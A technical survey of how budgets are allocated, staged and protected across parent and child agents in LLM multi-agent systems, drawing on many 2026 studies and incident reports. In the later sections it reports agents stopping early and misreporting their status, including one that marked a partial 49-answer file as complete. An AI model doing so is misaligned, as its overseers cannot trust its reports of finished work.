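Calculating the Shapley value exactly means testing every subset of agents, which is seven subsets for three agents and 1,023 for ten. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) estimates it from one finished run by having a language model trace which agent supplied each part of the answer. With three agents answering medical questions, this took a seventh as many calls as the full calculation and ranked the agents similarly (rank correlation 0.81). But the method gives little credit to an agent that merges and formats the work of others, even though damaging that agent's output could ruin the result, so a parent shouldn't cut its synthesis budget because of a low score.

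Removing an agent also changes what later agents read. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, prove that this biases the estimate and that more runs don't shrink the bias. Instead, they keep the record up to the agent's message, replace the message with another that the same agent might have written, and let the other agents finish. With four continuations per message, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 continuations, and two such references correlated at only 0.73 with each other. The method works only if the record contains everything that affects the rest of the run, which is rarely true of agents searching the live web.

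### How many runs a test needs

Two runs with the same split can end differently, so a single rerun is weak evidence about the split. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus ran each of their coding agents ten times on the same 500 bugs (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026). With nothing changed between runs, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Turning off random sampling didn't remove the variation. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then differed by a few words, and only one run fixed the bug.

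For a pass-or-fail task, the number of independent runs needed with each split is about

*n* = 15.7 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the average of the two success rates and *d* is the difference between them. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% takes roughly 1,570 runs per split. At 600,000 tokens each, the test would use nearly 1.9 billion tokens. A rise from 50% to 70% needs only about 94 runs per split, so small tests can catch gross errors but can't fine-tune a division.

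Running both splits on the same tasks usually helps, because easy tasks then succeed and impossible ones fail under both. Only the tasks on which the two runs disagree carry information. If they disagree on a fraction *D* of tasks, the number of pairs needed is about

*n* = 7.85 × (*D* − *d*²) / *d*²

Detecting a difference of five points takes about 930 pairs if the runs disagree on 30% of tasks and about 460 if they disagree on 15%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) reports a similar figure, a detectable difference of 5.2 points with 447 tasks. With 45 tasks, no difference of any size reached 80% power. The benefit of pairing varies with the agent. Bjarnason and colleagues tested one agent that was consistent enough for pairing to cut the number of runs to about a quarter, and another that varied almost as much on the same tasks as it would have on new ones.

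Graded scores can reduce the number of runs further. Suppose a grader marks reports from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and a better split raises the average by five points. Replacing *p*(1 − *p*) in the first formula with the variance of the marks gives about 250 runs per split. If the two splits' marks on the same task also have a correlation of 0.6, about 100 pairs are enough. This reduction disappears if most reports score close to 0 or 100, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that agents' results may well divide into complete successes and early failures.

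Repeating each task several times reduces the noise further, but the repeats don't count as new tasks. *ParanoiaEval* (2026) therefore averages three runs per task under each condition, takes the difference for each task, and resamples whole tasks 10,000 times to see how much the average difference varies. If a team found its splitting rule by automated search, it also has to repeat the search. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that confirming a 3.4-point gain between two methods that improve agents automatically takes 5 to 23 complete searches per method, depending on the benchmark.

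Even the smaller tests use a lot of compute. A transfer test with 460 pairs, at 600,000 tokens per run, uses 552 million tokens. If it finds a split that succeeds 55% of the time instead of 50%, each success will take about 109,000 fewer tokens, and the savings will match the tokens used by the test after about 9,200 more runs. A team with a steady flow of real jobs can avoid most of this extra compute by randomly assigning each job to one of the two splits. Without pairing, it needs the full 1,570 jobs per split, but it would have run those jobs anyway.

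## How to change the division while the agents are running

Testing splits over many runs improves the rule for later jobs. A parent can also correct a bad split during the run, using information it could only guess at the start. By then, the London subtask has finished, the permit researcher has opened a long document, and some of the budget is unused.

### When a running subtask should continue

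The parent should ignore what a child has already spent, because no decision can recover it. The useful comparison is between what the child's next tokens would add to the final answer and what the same tokens would add elsewhere. If *x* more tokens would raise the expected quality of the answer by *G*(*x*), the child should continue as long as some affordable *x* satisfies

*G*(*x*) / *x* > λ

where λ is the shadow price of a token. The parent has to consider more than the next turn because a child often needs several turns before it returns anything.

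Suppose a child has used 80,000 tokens and needs 20,000 more to finish, which would add 4 points to the report's quality. The best alternative is to check the Stockholm figures, which would add 6 points for 60,000 tokens. Continuing adds 2 points per 10,000 tokens and the check adds 1, so the child should continue. A parent that counted the 80,000 tokens already spent would get 0.4 points per 10,000 and wrongly stop the child. If the child then raises its forecast to 60,000 more tokens, continuing adds only 0.67 points per 10,000. The parent should now stop it and use the tokens for the check, even though the 80,000 already spent will have produced nothing.

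λ changes during the run. It falls when London returns 130,000 tokens, so a child that wasn't worth continuing may become worth it, which is a reason to pause children instead of ending them. If nobody else can use the remaining budget, λ is zero and any expected improvement justifies going on. The early stopping that Lin and colleagues simulated covers only children that are unlikely to finish. Under the continuation rule, a parent should sometimes stop a child that would succeed.

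### Why first grants should be small

A parent agent can divide its budget better once it knows more about the subtasks, but it learns this only by starting the work. It should therefore give each child a small part of the budget at first and hold back the rest until the first results come in.

Suppose a parent has 160,000 tokens and four possible leads, each with an independent 25% chance of being good. Following a good lead to the end takes 100,000 tokens and answers the question, but the parent can tell whether a lead is good after the first 20,000. If it commits to one lead, it succeeds 25% of the time. If it first spends 20,000 tokens on each lead, it has 80,000 left, exactly enough to finish one. It then succeeds whenever at least one lead is good, which happens 68% of the time. Trying the leads one at a time until one proves good gives the same chance of success and cuts average use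 from about 135,000 tokens to 109,000, but it takes longer.

In the congestion-charge run, the root could have given each of the three cities 50,000 of the 450,000 tokens at first. The London child would have finished after using 20,000, and the Singapore child would have reported that it had two schemes to cover. Even if Singapore and the third child had each used all 50,000, the root would still have had 330,000 tokens to divide between them.

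Staging adds overhead because at every pause the child has to report its findings and the parent has to take another turn to read them. If the child waits more than five minutes, its cache may also expire. The first grant therefore has to cover the child's orientation and enough work to reveal something that could change the split. If all the subtasks are alike, the parent learns nothing useful from the pause and should grant the full amounts immediately.

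### Successive halving

When the subtasks are alternative attempts at the same thing, successive halving is a simple way to stage the grants. The parent gives every attempt a small budget, drops the worse half, doubles the budget for the rest, and repeats. With eight attempts and 24 units of budget, it works like this:

| Round | Attempts running | Units each | Units used | Total per surviving attempt |
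|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 7 |

Each finalist receives 7 units, while an equal split would give each of the eight attempts 3. If an attempt needs 5 units to produce a usable answer, halving produces two answers to choose from and the equal split none.

Whether halving helps depends on how well early results predict final ones. The parent could instead start only three of the eight attempts, chosen at random, and give each 8 units. This would include the best attempt 37.5% of the time. With halving, the best attempt has to survive two cuts. If it survives each with probability *q*, it reaches the final round with probability *q*², which exceeds 37.5% only if *q* is above about 61%. If the cuts were random, *q* would be 50%. A parent that has only its children's confidence to go on may not reach 61%.

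Halving works badly for attempts that make slow progress at first. An attempt that spends its first unit reading the code may look worse than one that immediately writes a poor patch, and the parent will then drop it before the reading helps. Starting with fewer attempts reduces this problem because each can run longer before the first cut. Four attempts with 3 units each, followed by two with 6 more each, also use 24 units, but the parent makes its first cut after each attempt has used 3 units instead of 1.

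The method also fails when the answer needs every subtask. The root can't drop Stockholm just because London has made faster progress. It could still use halving inside the Singapore branch to choose among several ways of finding the number of permits sold in 1975.

### Showing an agent what it has left

An agent can adapt to its budget only if it knows how much remains. In *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) began by testing ordinary agents, which lacked this information. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro separate caps on web searches and pages opened. On BrowseComp, such an agent averaged 13.8 searches when the caps were 30 and 14.2 when they were 100. It left most of the larger budget unused, although it answered only 12.6% of the questions correctly.

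They then added a Budget Tracker, a short block of text after each tool result that lists how many searches and page visits the agent has used and how many remain. The prompt also advises the agent how to work at each level:

| Budget left | Searches at once | Pages to open | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3–5, varied | 2–3 | Explore broadly |
| 30–70% | 2–3, precise | 1–2 | Fill the main gaps |
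| 10–30% | 1 | At most 1 | Check one fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1 search or page, only if essential | | Answer |

With caps of 100, the tracker raised accuracy from 12.6% to 14.6%. With caps of 10, it raised accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, but part of that gain came from spending more, because the cost per question rose from 5.2 to 6.8 cents. The agent with the tracker and caps of 10 did about as well as the ordinary agent with caps of 100, which cost 9.9 cents per question.

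A coding test gives cleaner evidence. On the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, with a cap of 50 tool calls per bug, the tracker raised the share that Gemini 3 Flash fixed from 36.8% to 55.4%. With or without the tracker, the agent used about 46 calls per bug, at a cost of about 19 cents. Raising the cap to 60 without the tracker increased the share fixed to 53.2%, which suggests that many runs had been reaching the cap before they finished a fix. At a cap of 70, the gap was smaller, with 70.0% fixed with the tracker and 63.0% without it.

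### Pursuing a lead or leaving it

Liu and colleagues also built a larger system, BATS, around the tracker. The agent keeps its plan as a tree of steps, each marked pending, done, failed or partial, so that it doesn't repeat a search. When it proposes an answer, a separate model call checks the answer against every condition in the question and then chooses one of three outcomes:

- **Success:** every condition holds.
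- **Continue:** a few conditions remain unverified, but the approach is sound and the budget is large enough to correct it.
- **Pivot:** the approach has a basic flaw, the searches keep failing, or too little budget remains to rescue it.

This is a rough form of the continuation rule. The model assesses whether a lead is still promising and fits the remaining budget, but it doesn't calculate the gain per token or estimate λ.

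After a pivot, a summary of what the agent learned replaces its old history, and the next attempt starts from that summary. A parent can use the same step when a child's context is full of material the child no longer needs. In the earlier forecast, the permit researcher had a context of 20,500 tokens, mostly one long document, and seven more turns would have used 164,500 tokens. If it instead used one turn to write a 500-token summary and a fresh child took the seven turns, starting from 6,000 tokens, the total would be about 83,500. This works only if the summary holds everything the fresh child needs. In BATS, discarding old tool results hardly changed accuracy and reduced the cached tokens per question from 918,000 to 393,000.

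BATS keeps starting new attempts after a success until one of its tool budgets runs out, and a judge model then picks the best verified answer. To compare systems that divide their spending differently between thinking and searching, Liu and colleagues used a joint cost:

cost = token charges + Σ (calls to each tool × price per call)

Token charges follow the provider's prices for input, output and cached text, and each search or page visit costs $0.001.

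With Gemini 2.5 Pro and caps of 100 per tool, BATS scored 24.6% on BrowseComp, compared with 12.6% for the ordinary agent. On a similar set of questions in Chinese, it scored 46.0% against 31.5%. Both agents had the same caps, but on BrowseComp, BATS averaged 87 searches and cost about $1.10 per question, eleven times as much as the ordinary agent.

The comparison with repeated independent attempts is fairer. On the Chinese questions, a version of BATS that stopped at its first verified answer scored over 37% for about 23 cents, while a majority vote over independent attempts cost more than 50 cents to match that score. On BrowseComp, the version that stopped early scored 18.7%. Removing the verification step lowered this to 15.4%, and removing the planning step lowered it to 17.0%. Continuing past the first verified answer raised the score to 24.6%.

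### Choosing the next step as the budget shrinks

BATS reconsiders its approach when it has an answer to check. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, do so after every step. Their system keeps a tree of partial lines of research, and the model scores how much each new step has added. It scores the change because models tend to be overconfident when they rate a whole line of reasoning. The system then picks a branch to extend, with probability proportional to

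*V*^(1/*r*)

where *V* is the branch's value and *r* is the fraction of the budget left. If two branches have values of 0.8 and 0.4, the system picks the better one 67% of the time at the start, 80% when half the budget remains, and 94% when a quarter remains. Unlike successive halving, this never permanently drops a branch, so a slow starter can recover if it does so early enough.

The system was tested on four sets of multi-hop questions. Using GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model, the system answered 33.8% exactly right with at most 5 searches and 2,000 output tokens. Independent attempts with a majority vote scored 19.4% on the same budget and needed four times as much to reach 33.4%. These budgets don't count the tokens the model reads, including those it reads to score each step.

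At the middle budget, independent attempts scored 26.8%. A tree search that chose branches at random scored 21.5%, because it spread a small budget over too many branches. Adding the value scores raised the tree's score to 30.9%, and also making the choice depend on the remaining budget raised it to 38.8%. A parent that can't judge its children's progress may therefore do better with a few independent attempts than with a flexible search.

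Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, built on this kind of tree search. At each step, their program chooses between searching, breaking the question down, and answering. Simplified, it scores each action as

max(0, progress + structure − budget penalty) / cost

Progress is the model's estimate of what the action would add. Structure covers warning signs such as repeated searches or a missing link between two facts. The penalty lowers the score of further research more as the budget shrinks. If the penalty equalled λ times the compute the action uses, and progress and structure together gave the true gain, a positive score would mean that *G*(*x*)/*x* exceeds λ, so the action passes the continuation rule. The program uses fixed weights, so it needs no training.

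With a budget of two searches and 300 output tokens, the full method on Qwen3-32B had an average F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) of 0.52. Removing the budget penalty lowered the score the most, to 0.38. Removing any other part lowered it to about 0.40, close to the score of the original tree search, so the parts seem to work only together. In another comparison in the paper, the gain over the tree search was 6 to 18%, much less than these scores imply.

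Across four question sets and four budgets, the method beat BATS in 10 of 16 cases on this model. The advantage was clearest at small budgets, and BATS often did better at larger ones. Even the largest budget was only three searches and 500 output tokens, so these results are weak evidence of how the method would perform for a parent agent managing several hundred thousand tokens.

### A controller that deliberates

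A parent with many children may need more than a formula to decide what to do next. The staged controller that Dahal and colleagues tested at Meta goes through four steps before it assigns any work:

1. **Assess.** The controller reads the newest results, judges each one, and updates a short written account of the run. The full results stay in storage.
2. **Propose.** It lists possible next jobs without being shown the remaining budget, so that it doesn't rule out expensive options too early.
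3. **Evaluate.** It weighs those options against the remaining budget and chooses one. This is a judgement by the model, with no calculation of value per call.
4. **Dispatch.** It writes instructions for the workers and selects the earlier results each one should see, or it stops and submits an answer.

Each step can take several model calls, and all count toward the budget. If the controller uses *c* calls in a cycle and its workers use *w*, the budget falls from *b* to *b* − *c* − *w*. The single-call controller used the same workers, actions and limits, but based each decision on the full history of the run.

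The limit was 1,200 calls per task on ProgramBench and 100 on the other three benchmarks. The table gives the single-call controller's score first and the staged controller's second:

| Model | Olympiad proofs | ARC-AGI-2 | Long reasoning | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 → 91.3 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 53.5 → 62.7 | 46.9 → 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 63.7 → 71.5 |
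| Opus 4.8 | 78.0 → 80.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 | 65.3 → 66.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The staged controller scored higher in all 12 comparisons, with an average lead of 3.6 to 4.2 points depending on the benchmark. Some of the differences are small enough to be chance, especially on the olympiad set, which has only 30 problems. On ProgramBench with GPT-5.5, OpenAI's Codex scored 58.0% and the staged controller scored 71.5%. With Opus 4.8, Claude Code scored 65.5%, 1.7 points below the staged controller.

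The extra deliberation hurt when the budget was small. With Opus 4.8 and 400 calls on ProgramBench, the staged controller scored 56.6% and the single-call controller 62.7%. The staged controller was also slightly behind with GPT-5.5 at 400 calls. Its four steps take at least four calls per cycle, so with one worker call per cycle, a budget of 25 calls allows at most five cycles, while a controller that decides in one call could complete twelve. Extra deliberation can also hurt when calls are plentiful. On chess problems, the staged controller did worse than the single-call one, apparently because it kept reconsidering answers that were already right.

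Dahal and colleagues changed the written account, the four steps and the controller's access to storage together, so their comparison can't show which change helped. The controllers also didn't use equal numbers of calls, because the single-call controller with GPT-5.5 left most of its ProgramBench budget unused. The staged controller's gain is still real under a fixed limit, because unused calls have no value there. With Opus 4.8, the single-call controller went from using 376 calls to 768 as the limit rose, but gained only 2.6 points, so using more calls wasn't enough by itself.

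### Why changing the plan helped in some systems and not in others

Changing the split partway through brought no gain in the ZEBRA experiments. The variant that Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tried could only move budget between the last two phases. One difference is that the Meta controller had more options. After every batch of results, it could repair an old proof, start a new one, check a single step or stop. Much of the benefit of revising a plan probably comes from choosing different work, so a parent that can only resize its children's budgets is likely to gain less.

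Budget size also matters because a ZEBRA controller call costs roughly the same for every task, which is a large share of a budget of around one cent. A controller can recover that cost more easily in a run of 1,200 calls, but the results at 400 calls show that even a long run may be too short.

None of these experiments moved budget between branches of a recursive tree. BATS and the two tree-search systems control a single agent, and the Meta controller directs one level of workers. A root agent that moves tokens from Stockholm to the grandchildren in the Singapore branch has a harder problem, because it sees only what the Singapore child reports.

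The root also doesn't have enough tokens to review the split after every turn. If its context holds 30,000 tokens, each review adds 500 tokens of output, and three children take ten turns each, those reviews would use 915,000 tokens, more than its entire budget of 600,000. Three reviews would use 91,500. If the software keeps the children's forecasts up to date, it needs to call the root only when a child finishes, asks for more budget, or has a forecast outside its expected range.

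## What goes wrong when the budget runs out

Revising the split can't always keep a budget from running out, because agents tend to underestimate what they need and some subtasks fail no matter how many tokens they get. The loss depends on where in the tree the agent that runs out sits. In the congestion-charge run, the permit researcher can waste at most its own 60,000 tokens. If the Singapore agent runs out before it merges its children's findings, the loss can reach 150,000. If the root runs out before synthesis, it may have spent 600,000 tokens without producing a report.

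### A leaf that stops partway

When the software cuts off a leaf, the parent gets nothing or a fragment. A fragment can be worse, because the parent may not notice that anything is missing. Suppose the permit researcher is listing annual permit sales from 1975 to 1998 and runs out of tokens after 1977. The Singapore agent receives three correct figures in ordinary sentences, concludes that the records end there, and passes the mistake up to the root, which never sees the source.

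When a child runs out of budget before reporting, some systems send the parent whatever the child wrote last, and others send nothing. *SCAD* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, sends the last output when a branch returns no valid report. In *AOrchestra* (2026), where a main agent creates subagents as it needs them, the prompt for command-line tasks warns that a subagent loses its work if it runs out of steps before reporting.

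When a child agent reaches its limit without an answer, its parent can't tell from that one run whether the child needed more budget or was unlucky. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) tests agents on combining clinical evidence. In one condition, 43 of 160 runs ended without an answer, with agents often searching until they reached a cap of 40 messages. The researchers then repeated 42 of the runs that had hit the cap, this time allowing 80 messages. Fifteen finished within the original 40, twenty needed more, and seven hit the new cap.

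*Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Alam and colleagues, 2026) tested a hard token cap on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, which tried to repair 136 short Python programs four times each. With a cap of 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts, the model fixed 53.5% of the programs, compared with 73.5% without the cap. But it used only 1,179 tokens per successful repair instead of 13,720. Most of that reduction came from stopping runs that were making no progress, since a quarter of the uncapped runs reached a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens. The cap also discarded finished work, because when a reply took a run over the limit, the software ended the run without testing the program in that reply.

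On a second set of repairs, caps worth one, two and four attempts gave success rates of 63.0%, 70.8% and 82.4%. A weaker model fixed 11.1% of the programs without a cap and none with a cap.

### A parent that can't use its children's work

The Singapore agent reserves 30,000 tokens for merging two reports. If each child returns 20,000 tokens, the agent can read only one of them. Its own report will then cover either permits or tolls, even though it spent tokens on researching both. The children are at fault only if the task message set a length for their reports.

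A parent agent can also finish before it has read all of its subtasks' results. *Async-RBench* (2026) tests agents whose subtasks run in the background. The main agent's first call to finish ends the run even if some results haven't reached it, though the test records those results as unread. Production software could block the call to finish until the agent has read every required result.

A failure at the root wastes the most compute. *I burned all my tokens researching how to save tokens* (Kotrys, 2026) is a first-hand account of a single failed run at Quesma, a company that studies what AI agents cost. In July 2026, Kotrys asked Claude Code's deep-research command to survey how teams monitor and reduce their spending on AI. The run started 111 agents and queued 123 claims for checking. After about 30 minutes, it reached the usage limit of Kotrys's subscription, having checked 25 of the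 123 claims. The final synthesis never ran, so Kotrys had no results.

Kotrys blames the choice of model for the subagents, which inherit their parent's model by default and so all ran on the expensive Claude Fable 5. Kotrys then gave routine work to cheaper models and spread the load over three subscriptions, and could keep agents working for roughly ten times as long. These changes delay the limit, but a run can still reach it before the synthesis is done. If the run had stopped checking claims while it still had enough budget left for a final answer, it would have produced a short report from 25 checked claims.

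### Retries and runs that nothing stops

Retries can use up the budget of subtasks that haven't started. Suppose five subtasks run one after another, each should take 50,000 tokens, and all draw on a pool of 250,000. The first finishes normally. The second fails three times and succeeds on the fourth attempt, which empties the pool, so the other three never start. Each retry looked reasonable because it used only the 50,000 tokens expected for the subtask. To protect later subtasks, the parent agent can take the tokens for retries from the failing subtask's own budget or from a separate retry reserve.

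Without an effective limit, the run continues. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens* (rulestack, November 2026) reports that one prompt kept an agent running for 23 hours. Twenty-two long-lived "teammate" agents used 2.34 billion of the 3.57 billion tokens. This is also an operator's own account. No limit stopped the run before it had used several thousand times the congestion-charge budget.

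Agents can reach such a total without being stuck in a loop. The 22 teammates averaged about 106 million tokens each. An agent that reads 200,000 tokens of context each turn reaches that average in about 530 turns, or one turn every two and a half minutes for 23 hours. Most of the reading may have been cheap, since an earlier post in the same series put cache reads at 97% of the tokens in the agent's median run, which used 79.8 million tokens. A cap at ten times that median would have ended this run before it reached a quarter of its final size.

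### The catalogue of overruns

Khan collected reports of such overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source agent projects, using search terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Khan kept 110 of the 167 candidate pages, each of which reported a loss in dollars or tokens, described a specific mechanism, or included a maintainer's acknowledgement of the problem. Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents, 28 are gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 are requests for budget features, and 5 are borderline cases.

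Khan sorted all 110 by mechanism:

| Mechanism | Reports | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 | 12 |
| Costs that users can't see properly | 22 | 9 |
| Growing context | 13 | 7 |
| Storage that multiplies costs | 13 | 5 |
| No budget control available | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |
| Settings silently dropped on the way to the provider | 6 | 3 |
| Images and other media | 6 | 2 |

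The delegation group includes the fault in which several children draw on the same remaining budget at once. The counts cover the whole catalogue, not only the 63 confirmed incidents, so retry loops did not necessarily cause 27 of those 63.

The groups are uncertain. When a second person sorted the reports, the two raters agreed only moderately on the mechanism, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was clearly better only for hidden costs (0.78) and media (0.65). The raters agreed much more closely (0.84) on each report's type, such as an unfixed bug or a feature request.

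Khan can't give a rate of overruns because the search was for failures, and nobody counted the runs that stayed within budget. The search also left out closed products and incidents that companies kept private. In a second sample of 20 popular projects, chosen without budget-related search terms, 12 had at least one qualifying report. Only one person coded that sample, and the share of projects with a report can't be used to estimate the share of runs that overspend.

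The catalogue is better evidence of how large a loss can get. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, and another lost $235 in four days with Claude Code. One monitoring component used up to 2 million tokens in a single call. Khan found no case in which a framework prevented an overrun before any user had paid for it, but this is partly because people seldom file bug reports about overruns that never happened.

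### What users report

For *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent carried out a task in a way its user didn't expect. They sorted the 6,623 cases it found into 23 categories. The largest, with 15.4% of cases, was unbounded or idle execution, in which an agent keeps using time or tokens without making progress. Another 9.1% described an agent using far more resources than the task warranted, and 4.5% described one that stopped before the task was done. One user wrote that an agent had apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

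These figures are shares of complaints, and people post about what annoys them, so Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users, showing each one examples from five categories. Of the 17 who rated unbounded execution, 11 had experienced it. Across all categories, how often Reddit users complained about a failure was almost unrelated to how many participants had experienced it. Participants rated stopping early as less serious than most other failures. They may underestimate this failure when the agent that stops is a grandchild, because the user never sees that agent's work.

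### Stopping too soon

An agent that sees its budget running low may stop while it could still do useful work. Sometimes its instructions require this. *AOrchestra*'s prompt for research tasks tells a subagent to finish as soon as five steps remain, which gives up a tenth of a 50-step budget but a third of a 15-step one.

Most measured early stopping happens long before the budget is tight. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) examined runs on two sets of long tasks. On AutoLab, 65.6% of runs ended because the agent chose to stop, typically with about two thirds of the budget left. On FrontierSWE, 77.4% of runs ended before the 20-hour limit. Agents were more likely to stop soon after an improvement than after a long stretch without one, so they seem to stop because they have something to submit rather than because they have run out of ideas.

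*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents that could check their remaining tokens, computing resources and time at any point. Both left more than half of their token budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected its paper again. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), an agent with 5 million tokens handed in a partial file of 49 answers and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million left. In that study, 21 of 60 runs used up the same budget, and some of those agents did substantially better when the researchers let them continue.

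A visible limit can also lead agents to use their whole budget instead of stopping early. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave small models a source that kept returning useless results. When a counter showed how many of their eight actions remained, the models gave between 51% and 79% of their answers on the eighth. Doubling the limit moved those answers to the sixteenth action and roughly doubled the tool calls, with no gain in success. So there is little evidence that a shrinking budget is the main reason agents stop early. Either way, a parent agent can protect itself by comparing what a child returns with the original request.

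### How large a reserve to keep

A parent's reserve has to cover reading the reports and writing the answer. For *k* reports of *r* tokens each and an answer of *a* tokens, the minimum is

reserve = *k* × *r* + *a*

With 3,000-token reports and a 15,000-token answer, the reserve depends on the number of children:

| Children | Reserve needed | Share of a 300,000 budget | Share of a 3,000,000 budget |
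|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24,000 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 45,000 | 15% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 105,000 | 35% | 3.5% |

No fixed percentage works for every budget and number of children. A parent that always keeps 15% of its budget for reading reports and writing the synthesis has exactly enough for ten children when the budget is 300,000 tokens. With thirty children, it can read only ten of the reports before it has to start writing. With a budget of 3 million tokens, it would hold back 450,000 when it needs only 45,000 for ten reports. The parent can also ask for shorter reports. Thirty reports of 1,000 tokens fit into the same 45,000, but they leave out detail that the synthesis may need.

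The formula assumes that the parent starts with an empty context and does everything in one turn. If its context already holds *L* tokens and synthesis takes *t* turns, the reserve grows to about

*t* × (*L* + *k* × *r*) + *a*

With 20,000 tokens of context, ten reports and three turns, that is 165,000 tokens, or 55% of the smaller budget. It is worse still if the parent takes a turn whenever a report arrives. Its reading then adds up to

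*k* × *L* + *r* × *k*(*k* + 1)/2

which is 365,000 tokens for ten reports, more than the entire budget. A parent with a token budget should therefore wait for all its children and read their reports together.

The extra turns add little to the cost in dollars. On Claude Fable 5.2 with caching, synthesizing ten reports in one turn costs about 90 cents, including 60 cents for writing the answer, and taking three turns adds about 2 cents. The reserve has to be in the same unit as the budget.

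A parent needs a separate reserve for retries. Suppose ten children get 20,000 tokens each and each has an independent 10% chance of failing. On average one will fail, but a reserve for one retry is too small about a quarter of the time. A reserve for two retries, or 40,000 tokens, covers 93% of runs. With the 45,000 for a one-turn synthesis, the parent holds back 85,000 of its 300,000 tokens. Every parent in the tree has to make the same calculation for its own children.

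### Saving work before the limit

The simplest protection is to have a usable answer before the tokens run out. In Li and colleagues' tree search, if the agent has no answer when its searches run out or its remaining tokens fall below a set share, the software stops the search and has the model answer from the most promising branch. *Just-In-Time Agent Memory with Runtime Agentic Research* (2026) does not count the final step toward its limit of 20 rounds, so a run that uses all 20 can still build a result from what it has found. Up to 4.7% of its runs needed this, depending on the benchmark. The parent therefore has to budget for 20 rounds plus the final step.

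An agent forced to answer when its budget runs out can still reach much of the accuracy it would have had with a larger budget. In one test, Liu and colleagues made agents answer from their progress so far once their tool budget ran out. An agent that could see its remaining budget got 29.8% of a set of Chinese research questions right with a tool budget of 3, and 37.4% with a budget of 200.

Saving partial findings costs little. A child agent that writes a 500-token summary every five turns writes 2,000 extra tokens over 20 turns, which cost 8 cents on Fable 5.2. Rereading those summaries on later turns adds 15,000 input tokens. If the software stores each summary outside the child, a crash or hard cut-off loses at most five turns of work.

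Many frameworks still lack a good way to stop. In Khan's catalogue, a maintainer of OpenAI's Agents SDK admits to having nothing "amazing" for runs that exceed their turn limit.

### Warning a child in time

A warning lets the child report before the software cuts it off. *SCAD* tells a branch near its token limit to keep its strongest evidence, state what remains to be done, and return. *AOrchestra* asks for the same kind of information to show the next subagent what to repeat and what to avoid.

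The hard part is timing the warning. In the original split, the permit researcher from the earlier forecast had 60,000 tokens. With that budget, it has used 19,500 tokens after three turns, and the long document has pushed its context to 20,500. Another turn of research would leave it fewer than 20,000 tokens, too few to read its context again and write a report. It therefore has to report on its fourth turn, which it starts with two thirds of its budget unspent. A warning when 10% of the budget remains would come far too late, and even one at 50% would be too late. The software should warn the child when its remaining tokens will cover only one more turn of work and a final turn for the report.

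Telling an agent its budget may not change much unless the software also makes the agent report. Nabi and colleagues compared a sentence announcing the cap with an irrelevant sentence of similar length. The model fixed 57.9% of the programs with the announcement and 60.7% with the irrelevant sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. A countdown on every turn did no better than a meaningless status line. The model fixed 7.2 percentage points more programs with the irrelevant sentence than with no added sentence, so without such a control, researchers can mistake the effect of any added text for the effect of a budget message.

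These results seem to conflict with Liu and colleagues' Budget Tracker, which raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on real software bugs by nearly 19 points. Liu and colleagues didn't compare the tracker with an irrelevant message, but the gain is much larger than the 7 points Nabi and colleagues saw. The tracker also counted tool calls, which an agent can plan around more easily than tokens, and it worked with a stronger model on longer tasks. Nabi and colleagues' agent produced a complete program on every turn, so it had no research to finish and little reason to behave differently near the limit.

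### Marking unfinished work

Including a status in every report keeps the parent agent from mistaking a partial result for a finished one. *HTN-Orchestrate* (2026) marks each result as either "resolved" or "exhausted and unresolved", and keeps the partial evidence for unresolved results. If the whole attempt fails, the next one starts with the open questions and the facts already found, each with a supporting quotation and its source.

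A child can report its status in a few tokens, but it may report the wrong one. The agent that marked 49 answers as a complete file would presumably have called its result resolved. When the software cuts a child off, it should label the result as cut off itself and leave the child to list what is missing. The parent can also check anything it can count. If it asked for permit sales in 24 years and received three figures, the report is incomplete whatever its label.

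The order of the work also matters. If the root agent first gets a basic answer for each of the three cities, it can still write a complete report if the tokens run out during the second round. This approach sacrifices some depth and uses extra turns to restart each subtask. With plenty of tokens, it would be better to let each child finish in one go.

### Asking for more or giving up

A child agent that is running low on budget can ask its parent for help before it runs out. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets a child pause at any step and send its status, a request, and the evidence behind the request. The child can ask for more budget, different tools or a changed task, or it can recommend stopping. The parent then adjusts the assignment or ends it, and a child that continues keeps its context.

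Without such requests, a parent may not learn of a problem until the child finishes. If a child works for 40 steps and the problem is equally likely to start at any of them, the parent has only about a one-in-eight chance of learning of it within five steps.

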